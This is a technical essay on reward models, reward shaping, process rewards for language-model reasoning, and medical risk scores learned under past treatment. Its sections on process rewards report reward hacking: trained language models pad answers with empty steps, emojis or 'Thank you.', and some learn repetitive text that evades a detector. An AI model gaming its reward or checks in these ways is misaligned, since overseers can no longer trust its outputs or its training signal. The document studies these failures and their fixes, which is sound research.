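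Reinforcement learning can make an answer far more than 16 times as likely. Under the KL-penalized objective from the previous section, the ideal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(R/β), where R is the range of the scores and β is the strength of the penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 22,000. Without a penalty, the policy has no such limit and can concentrate on an answer that the initial policy almost never wrote. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

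### What benchmark scores still predict

Accuracy is still useful despite these results. Wen and colleagues found positive correlations for both methods, and in Razin and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy combined with variance predicted gains best. They also found that with more accurate reward models, the policy usually reached a given true reward while moving less far from its starting point.

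Benchmark scores are most useful for predicting how well reward models perform in best-of-N selection. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its test gave larger gains when they selected among programs and mathematical solutions written by the language model tulu-2-13b. For RLHF, the evidence is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training, possibly because developers had by then tuned their models to that benchmark, making the remaining score differences a poor measure of quality.

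*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluates more than 100 reward models on a harder test than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users, so reward models are less likely to have seen them in training. In most categories, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so chance is 25% instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The best model picked the right answer for 98% of the prompts that test whether an answer stays on topic, but for only 66% of those with precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

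One category, called Ties, tests more than the order of two answers. It uses prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If a reward model strongly preferred "red" to "green", reinforcement learning would push the policy to answer "red" every time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal this preference, because neither answer is wrong.

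Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-N results, but they call the scores only a helpful signal for PPO. PPO results can drop significantly if the reward model doesn't come from the same line of models as the policy, so they warn against simply choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score. One possible explanation, based on Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model from another line may separate the policy's answers less clearly.

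## Step-quality scores paid as extra reward

A reward model that scores finished answers gives one reward per answer. Developers often want to guide a policy earlier, so they score every intermediate state and add each score to the reward as a shaping term. The policy's total reward then depends on how many states it visits as well as how good they are, so even perfectly accurate scores can train bad behaviour.

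Suppose a classifier correctly gives a nearly finished task a 0.9 chance of success. Finishing gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt at the task). If the agent also receives the classifier's score as reward at every step, waiting for ten steps adds 9 to its total reward, and it can still finish afterwards. Discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step rarely removes the incentive to wait. Waiting one step and then finishing is worth 0.9 + γ, which is more than 1 for any γ above 0.1, and designers usually choose a γ close to 1.

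The classifier ranks the states correctly, since the finished state scores 1. A program that moved to the highest-scoring next state would finish immediately. The score of 0.9 was also accurate for the policy that supplied the training data, which usually went on to finish, but it is no longer accurate once the agent has learned to wait.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot soccer, where rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

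### Avoiding the end of the episode

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator outputs D, the probability that a step came from the expert rather than the agent, and steps with a higher D earn a higher reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the formula for turning D into a reward can itself bias the agent. A common choice, −log(1 − D), is positive whenever D is above 0. The agent gets no reward after the episode ends, so it earns more reward by keeping the episode going.

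Their smallest example has a start, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. The agent goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move to the middle, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back, which the expert never makes. The rewards are then log 2 = 0.69, log 3 = 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's path and 2.44 for the detour. The discriminator identifies the wrong move with certainty, but the agent gets a reward of 0 for it instead of a penalty and can then collect the 0.69 a second time.

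With this formula, even an untrained discriminator can seem useful. Kostrikov and colleagues tried one that output 0.5 for every step. The constant positive reward taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to stay upright, because falling ends the episode. The agent reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than one trained to copy the demonstrations directly. The same formula did harm on tasks that the agent should finish quickly. A simulated robot arm completely failed to learn to reach for blocks or push them together, despite 600 human demonstrations.

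The alternative formula log D is never positive, so it has the opposite bias and rewards the agent for ending the episode early, even by failing. The log p reward for robot success classifiers has this bias too if the robot can end an attempt.

To remove both biases, Kostrikov and colleagues added a special state that follows the end of an episode and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert finishes and stops, an agent that finishes now keeps receiving reward. With this change and a more data-efficient training algorithm, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The same correction works in the waiting example. If γ is 0.99, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 if the finished state keeps earning its score of 1. But this depends on accurate scores. If the classifier gave the nearly finished state 0.95 and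 the finished one 0.94, waiting would again be worth more than finishing.

### Paying for changes in the score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that is safe even when the scores are wrong. Let Φ(s) be any score for states, which they call a potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, *potential-based shaping* pays

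F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

the discounted new score minus the old one.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, and the agent can repeat this forever. Under potential-based shaping, moving back also loses the 3 points gained by moving forward, so the two moves together lose 2 points, the same as without shaping.

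The general argument adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The reward for step i arrives with a discount of γⁱ, so it contributes γⁱ⁺¹Φ(s_{i+1}) − γⁱΦ(s_i). Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't change Φ(s₀), because s₀ is fixed before it acts. But it can influence where the episode ends, so the designer must set Φ(s_N) to zero. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, however inaccurate Φ is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward can change the best policy in some tasks.

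Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how shaping can mislead an agent when final states don't have a potential of zero. In the example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can move to one of two final states. One gives a real reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no real reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the moves are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no real reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. The last state of an episode stopped by a time limit also needs a potential of zero, but the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

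A success classifier makes this rule easy to break, because the classifier's output is the natural score for a finished attempt. If γ is 1 and the classifier gives 0.6 to an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, keeping that score gives the robot 0.6 in extra reward for the mistake.

In the waiting example, finishing immediately now has a value of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, each step of waiting gives a reward of −0.009, and finishing after ten such steps has a total value of 0.99¹⁰ − 0.9, or about 0.004. Waiting ten steps lowers the value by about 0.096, exactly as much as it would without shaping.

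### How accuracy affects learning speed

Potential-based shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action available in that state: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because the amount is the same for each action, their order doesn't change. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

A good potential can still make learning much easier. If Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy, the expected reward for an action, including the shaping, is its advantage under that policy. This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can recognize a mistake from the next reward without waiting for the end of the episode. (Process advantage verifiers, which also reward progress, measure it under a different policy.)

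Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent lost 1 point per step, and its moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. The agent learned faster with this potential than without shaping, even when the potential was halved, which made it a much poorer estimate of the true value.

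A bad potential slows learning by giving the agent a misleading start. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that, for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial action values. For these algorithms, an error in the potential is a wrong initial estimate that experience corrects. The guarantee concerns the best policy, which a training run that stops early may not have reached.

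The formula also implies that such shaping can add little for language models. With γ = 1 and a reward R for the final answer, the shaped return from state s_t onward is R − Φ(s_t), which has the same form as the credit that PPO already computes from its value network when λ = 1. Under GRPO, the shaping would have no effect, because all solutions to one problem start from the same state, so shaping shifts their returns by the same amount and the normalization removes that shift.

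### The cost of taking differences

Differences between scores are less reliable than the scores themselves. Suppose each step raises the true chance of success by 0.05, and the scorer's errors in different states are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14, almost three times the true progress. If the reward is this difference, the agent gets a positive reward for such a step only 64% of the time. A raw score of 0.9 with an error of 0.10 looks far more dependable, which may be one reason developers use raw scores as the reward.

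The noise does not build up over an episode. After 16 steps the true progress is 0.80, and the error in the total is still 0.14, because the extra reward the agent gets for entering an overrated state is subtracted when it leaves. A training algorithm accounts for this only if it considers both steps. Scoring the same pair of states again doesn't help, since a fixed network makes the same error each time.

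Shared errors cancel here as they did in TD-Gammon. If the errors of successive states have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference shrinks to 0.045, and the difference has the right sign 87% of the time.

### Step scores added to a correctness reward

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of adding a process reward model's raw scores to the reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems with known answers. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and the process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step.

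To label a step for the process reward model, a larger model continued from it eight times. The step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing therefore usually counts as correct, because it leaves the answer as reachable as before.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks the most probable next token and when it samples. Except where a row is marked otherwise, the policy trained for five passes through the data.

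| Reward | Most probable tokens | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness and an outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness and step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness and normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Correctness and normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
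| Correctness and step scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness and step scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness and step scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The outcome reward model neither helped nor harmed, probably because it only estimates whether an answer is correct, which is already known during training. But after one training pass with the step scores, the model was less than half as accurate as before training, despite a KL penalty.

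The policy had learned to write many short, empty steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", which scored 0.98 and 0.96. Much later, it wrote steps that consisted of the word "nothing" or an emoji. The process reward model gave these steps low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but even a low score added to the total. The whole answer earned 146 points, 29 times as much as a correct final answer.

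Gao, Xu and colleagues then tested some common remedies on a correct solution that they had padded with nonsense or repetition. Even with a length penalty, the padded version could still have a higher total than the original. The same could happen when they divided the rewards by the number of steps, if the padding repeated the final sentence.

### Clip and Delta

They proposed two corrections of their own. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

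reward = min(score − η, 0).

If η is 0.8, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets 0 and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.67. An extra step can no longer increase the total reward but can reduce it, which gives the policy a mild reason to write fewer steps.

*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last step gets only the correctness reward. When these rewards are summed from step k to the end, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the score of step k plus the correctness reward. Padding the rest of the solution therefore adds nothing to the credit for step k.

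Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite direction. A step's own score drops out of its long-run credit under Ng's rule but stays under Delta, because the term that would cancel it belongs to the previous step's reward, and PPO credits a step only with rewards from that step onward. Delta thus stops scores from accumulating but doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the scorer gives a worse next step a higher score, training still pushes the policy towards that step. An empty but safe step can also still get more credit than a useful step that gets a low score.

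With both corrections, the step scores helped a little. Across six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding them to the correctness reward changed MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and by +0.4 to +1.8 points with sampling. Eleven of the twelve changes were gains, but most are small enough that confirming any one of them would require repeated training runs.

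*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee holds only if training adds differences between scores to the reward and sets the final potential to zero. This experiment used raw scores and met neither condition. The guide also describes process reward models as harder to exploit than outcome reward models, but in this experiment only the process reward model led to exploitation.

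### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they usually rate each solution by its worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that training should do the same. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. Using it to choose among 1,024 answers from another model gave 62.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 42.4% for a single answer and 57.4% for a majority vote.

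Using the sum of the same scorer's scores as a reward made training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapse at step 25, with or without an added correctness reward. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

In one nine-step solution, the first three steps planned the work and scored well, but some of the later steps were wrong. With summed scores, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the first wrong step received −1.07. Training on such credits makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to attempt a solution, and it eventually learned to write a plan and stop.

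*Minimum-form credit* assigns the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with weights that sum to 1, and then sum as usual. With their setting of T = 0.1, a step that scores 0.5 lower than another gets about 148 times its weight, so the sum is close to the minimum. In the nine-step example, which uses a softer setting, the planning steps received between −0.14 and −0.23 and the first wrong step received −0.32. Repeating a good step no longer increases the credit, because an extra step can't raise a minimum.

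The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks. The correctness reward used known answers for all of the roughly 8,000 training problems, while the combined reward used them for only a tenth.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness only | Minimum-form step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
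| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Cheng and colleagues report 49.3% for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five scores they list average 48.3%. The combined reward's large gain on that model comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, accuracy under the three rewards differs by no more than a point. On the other two models, the combined reward's advantage doesn't depend on AMC23. Runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as runs without them in about 30% of the training steps.

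These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened later. Around training step 270, training on step scores alone broke down, with the scores still rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores text from left to right, without information about whether a solution will follow, so it gave these answers high scores. Every run with step scores alone eventually failed in this way. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

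Even the combined reward failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At training step 361, some long and highly repetitive answers began to pass the correctness check, and training collapsed within five updates. Using a detector to deny such answers any reward hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

### Policies that decide what counts as a step

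Unlike a robot, whose steps have a fixed length, a language model decides where its own steps begin and end. Three 2026 papers describe how this affects training with process rewards. In one, *Save the Good Prefix*, the policy labels its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and a program splits the solution at these labels. The paper warns that the policy can divide one step into many small ones to increase the amount of rewarded text. Shortening the rewarded part of the solution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

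*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes policies that repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. The paper's reward for a calculus problem is given once for the whole solution, so repeating steps can't accumulate reward. The exact answer earns 1, a specific near miss earns 0.6, and any other answer earns partial credit for its reasoning. A solution that goes in circles without reaching the exact answer loses 0.3, and one without a properly marked final answer loses 0.5. The total can't fall below zero.

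*ExpRL* (2026) found the opposite distortion. Its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, usually split its solutions under several headings, which the researchers used as step boundaries. After training with process rewards and a penalty for answers over a length limit, many solutions had one heading or none. A related model trained without the length penalty kept a much wider range of step counts. The researchers therefore attribute the change to the combination of process rewards and the penalty, although the two runs also started from different models.

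## Medical risk scores learned under past treatment

In most of the earlier cases, a program searched for high scores or trained a policy to earn them. A medical risk score can do harm without either, when a doctor uses a patient's predicted risk of death to decide where to treat the patient. If the prediction reflects the care that similar patients received in the past, it can be accurate and still lead the doctor to make the wrong choice.

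In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) built eight models to predict which patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of these patients died. The researchers hoped to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable.

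### The asthma pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule-learning program found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. A talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that other patients may not reach care as quickly. Without hospital treatment, patients with asthma would be at much higher risk.

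This explanation is based on knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma patients. Caruana and colleagues did not test it by comparing asthma patients who received intensive care with those who didn't.

The models were good by the usual measure, AUROC. When Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on the same records, AUROC on 4,352 test patients ranged from 0.843 for logistic regression to 0.857 for GA2M, which adds up separate contributions to risk from each feature and from some pairs of features. The project's original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records.

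On a second dataset, Caruana and colleagues give 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures apparently come from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which tested predictions of death or another severe outcome on 686 patients. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but 0.774 when trained on 1,601.

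The researchers nevertheless decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients, and chose logistic regression instead. They could not inspect the network, but they reasoned that it must have learned the asthma pattern too, perhaps along with other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight. Because the network, the most accurate model, never guided anyone's care, the harm they foresaw was not observed.

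### The value of a patient's state under the old policy

In reinforcement-learning terms, the patient's condition is the state, the place of treatment is the action and survival is the outcome. The records show what happened under the doctors' past policy, so a model trained on them estimates V(s) for that policy. To decide whether to admit a patient, a doctor needs the difference between two action values, Q(s, hospital) − Q(s, home). The 1997 data covered only hospital patients, so they contained no outcomes for treatment at home.

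The numbers in this example are hypothetical. There are 100 patients in each group.

| Group | Deaths with hospital care | Deaths at home | Lives saved by hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Without asthma | 10 | 12 | 2 |

Suppose the hospital used to admit everyone. A perfectly accurate score gives patients with asthma a risk of 5% and the others a risk of 10%. If the hospital now has only 100 beds and fills them with the patients at highest predicted risk, it sends everyone with asthma home. Then 10 admitted patients and 20 patients at home die, 30 in total. If it admits the patients with asthma instead, 5 admitted patients and 12 at home die, 17 in total. Assigning the beds by lottery would lead to 23.5 deaths on average.

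The score does worse than a lottery even though it predicts past outcomes without error. More data of the same kind or a better model would not help, because the score estimates the wrong quantity for this decision. It would be the right quantity for a health insurer that expects hospitals to keep treating these patients as before. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls a pneumonia model good for insurance but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

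Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 1997, when they wrote that their approach assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Their main test measured how many of the patients whom a model predicted to survive had died. Among the 30% of patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. But all of these patients had been in hospital, so the test could not check the assumption about risk at home, and the asthma pattern is a case where that assumption fails.

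The 2005 study included patients treated at home, but its estimate of the benefits had a similar weakness. At one threshold, the neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 (1.3%) had a severe outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8%) did. So at least 114 of the network's 394 patients must have been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

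### Harmful predictions that come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful score's predictions can still match outcomes after doctors start using it, so comparing the two may not reveal the harm.

In their example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited.

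Van Amsterdam and colleagues give no survival figures for this example, so the figures in the table are hypothetical, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

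The model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before because its use has made the low-scoring patients worse off.

The general result concerns a model with two possible scores. Let q be the share of patients with the higher score, and let a and b be the rates of the predicted outcome among patients with the higher and lower scores. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who had the higher score, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who had the lower score:

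sensitivity = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

specificity = (1 − q)(1 − b) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)].

With only two scores, the AUROC is the average of these two numbers. Both increase when a rises or b falls.

Now suppose the predicted outcome is survival, the treatment helps everyone, and doctors start treating only the patients with the higher score. This raises a if they previously treated nobody, and lowers b if they previously treated everyone. The AUROC goes up in both cases, but more patients survive in the first case and fewer in the second.

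Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful if its use worsens outcomes for a group of patients. Their main theorem assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of two patient groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. A high AUROC before deployment doesn't rule out harm, because harm depends only on the change in treatment and its effect.

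They also calculated outcomes for many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. In some harmful cases the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, so the problem can arise without an unusual reversal like the one in the radiotherapy example.

Under the theorem's assumptions, a developer can still combine the change in AUROC with the old and new treatment policies to work out whether the model did harm. The table leaves out cases where outcomes did not change.

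| New policy | Old policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

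The asthma example belongs in the second row. If the hospital followed the score, the AUROC would fall from 0.59 to 0.40, so monitoring would reveal the mistake, but only after the extra deaths. In the radiotherapy example, the same monitoring would make the new policy look successful.

A calibration check would catch the radiotherapy mistake, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if nobody's treatment changes or if it changes only where treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model with stable calibration is useless for treatment decisions, but such a model can be useful when treatments have side effects or costs. If the centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead,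 survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and half the patients would have avoided an ineffective treatment.

These results show that harm can go unnoticed, but they do not measure how often it does. The paper analyses no patient data, and real models use many features and replace treatment policies that already differed between patients. But doctors do make the kind of decision it describes. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to spare patients with a poor prognosis the burden of treatment expected to be futile.

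### When treating by risk works

Risk scores can still guide treatment well if higher-risk patients also benefit more. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention cholesterol-lowering drugs, which doctors give to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If a drug prevents a fixed share r of heart attacks, it lowers an untreated risk of p by r × p, so ranking people by untreated risk also ranks them by benefit.

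Suppose that a drug prevents 30% of heart attacks, and that two groups of 100 people have untreated risks of 20% and 5%. Treating the high-risk group prevents 6 heart attacks, while treating the other prevents 1.5. The score's AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.63 once the high-risk group takes the drug, because the groups' outcomes have become more alike. A hospital that judged the score by its AUROC might abandon a policy that was working.

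This argument works only if the score estimates risk without the treatment. If many people in the training data already took the drug, their recorded risk is too low, as it was for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Benefit also doesn't always rise with risk. When ventilators are scarce, doctors may reserve them for patients with a good prognosis, assuming the sickest would gain less. Even an accurate risk score can't show whether higher-risk patients benefit more or less, so answering that requires evidence about the treatment itself.

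### Measuring the effect of treatment

The pneumonia researchers' remedy was to edit the model. With logistic regression or GA2M, a doctor can set the contribution of asthma to zero or make it positive. But this only works for errors that somebody recognizes. In GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Setting a weight to zero also doesn't provide the missing estimate of risk at home. In the hypothetical example, it would give everyone the same score, so choosing by score would be no better than a lottery.

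A more direct solution is to estimate the *conditional average treatment effect*, which is the difference between the expected outcomes with and without treatment for patients with given features, or equivalently the difference between the action values. Random assignment allows an unbiased estimate because treated and untreated patients with the same features then differ only by chance. In the hypothetical pneumonia example, the estimated effect of admission would be 15 lives saved per 100 patients with asthma and two per 100 other patients.

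For pneumonia, however, Cooper and colleagues rejected random assignment to home or hospital as unethical, because some severely ill patients would end up at home. They planned instead to predict outcomes separately for each setting, using records from both. This avoids treating survival in hospital as survival at home. But doctors tend to send healthier patients home, so the comparison is fair only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors never treated a certain kind of patient at home, the records can't show what would happen there. But the neural network in the 2005 study made one prediction per patient, without using the place of treatment as an input.

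Researchers can also test the decision policy without randomizing the treatment. Cooper and colleagues proposed giving the model to a random selection of clinicians. The model would count as useful if these clinicians' patients did at least as well as other clinicians' patients and more of them stayed at home. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomized trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. Such a trial directly measures the model's effect on patients, which depends partly on whether doctors follow its predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because care may change in other ways at the same time.

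A model can still harm a small group without changing the average result much. If 5% of pneumonia patients had asthma and the model's use raised their death rate by 15 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only 0.75 points, and better decisions for other patients could offset that increase. A trial would therefore need to examine groups that used to receive unusually intensive care separately, and include enough of those patients to detect a difference.

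## Testing and training a scorer on the choices it will make

A simulator can return to the same state and try every candidate action from there, whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient twice and needs a trial to learn what a different decision would have led to. With a simulator, developers can test a scorer on the comparisons it will make in use. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this by checking how often a value network picked the best of five steps, and Bakshi and Bose similarly calibrated their planner on 100 pairs of its own proposals. Rewards for training need a different test, such as Luo and colleagues' check on the initial policy's attempts.

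### Three measures within a state

*Within-state AUROC* compares the scores of successful and failed candidates from the same state. It gives every pair equal weight, while the program executes only the top candidate. Suppose 8 of 16 candidates succeed, and the scorer ranks one failure first, then all the successes, then the other failures. The AUROC is 0.875, but the program executes a candidate that fails.

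*Top-choice accuracy* is the share of states in which the best candidate gets the highest score. It measures the part of the ranking that the program uses, but it treats a trivial mistake and a disastrous one alike. *Regret* is the value lost by not choosing the best candidate, so it is higher for worse mistakes. In this hypothetical example, two scorers have the same top-choice accuracy but very different regret.

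| | Values of the candidates | Chosen by first scorer | Chosen by second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| State 2 | 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Top-choice accuracy | | 50% | 50% |
| Average regret | | 0.005 | 0.30 |

Regret is harder to measure, because noise in the trials makes the best candidate look better than it is. Suppose 16 identical candidates each have a 20% chance of success and a developer tries each one once. There is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. An oracle that picks a successful candidate therefore seems to raise the success rate from 20% to 97%, and any scorer seems to have a large regret, even though all the candidates are equally good. Developers can reduce this error by trying each candidate several times.

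If every candidate succeeds or every candidate fails, the within-state AUROC is undefined and the measured regret is zero whatever the scorer does. Including many such states in the average regret makes all scorers look alike, while leaving them out hides how rarely the choice matters. A report should therefore give both the share of states with mixed outcomes and the scorer's performance in them. Candidates with the same outcome can also differ in their chance of success, since one with a 95% chance and one with a 99% chance will usually both succeed in a single trial.

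### Six informative states out of 48

*Beyond Visual Quality* applied these measures to the world action model Cosmos Policy on four RoboCasa tasks. The researchers saved the first four decision points from three attempts at each task, which gave 48 states. In each state, they sampled 16 candidates, executed the first 16 movements of each, and let the policy finish the task, using the same random seeds for every candidate.

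The three scores tested were the model's own learned value, the similarity between the current image and the predicted one, and a vision-language model's estimate of the probability that the task was more complete in the predicted image than in the current one.

All 16 candidates succeeded in 32 states and all 16 failed in 10, so the choice affected the outcome in only six.

| Rule for choosing | Success in all 48 states | Successes in the six mixed states | Within-state AUROC |
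|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.9% | 1.06 expected | 0.50 |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 0 | 0.54 |
| Image similarity | 68.8% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Vision-language model | 66.7% | 0 | 0.40 |
| Oracle with access to outcomes | 79.2% | 6 | |

The success rates in the first column look respectable, but every rule gets 32 of the 48 states right automatically.

Six states are too few to show much. On average, 18% of the candidates in a state succeeded, and choosing at random would fail in all six states about 31% of the time. If the scorers ranked these candidates at random, the average AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so both 0.54 and 0.40 are well within the range expected by chance.

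The six states are also not independent. Five came from the task of turning off a stove, and four of those came from a single attempt. Without that attempt, the oracle's advantage over a random choice falls from 10.3 points to 4.0. The researchers say that the results don't establish below-random performance. To measure an average AUROC with a standard error of 0.02, they would need about 100 independent mixed states. If one state in eight is mixed, as here, that means about 800 states and 13,000 simulated runs.

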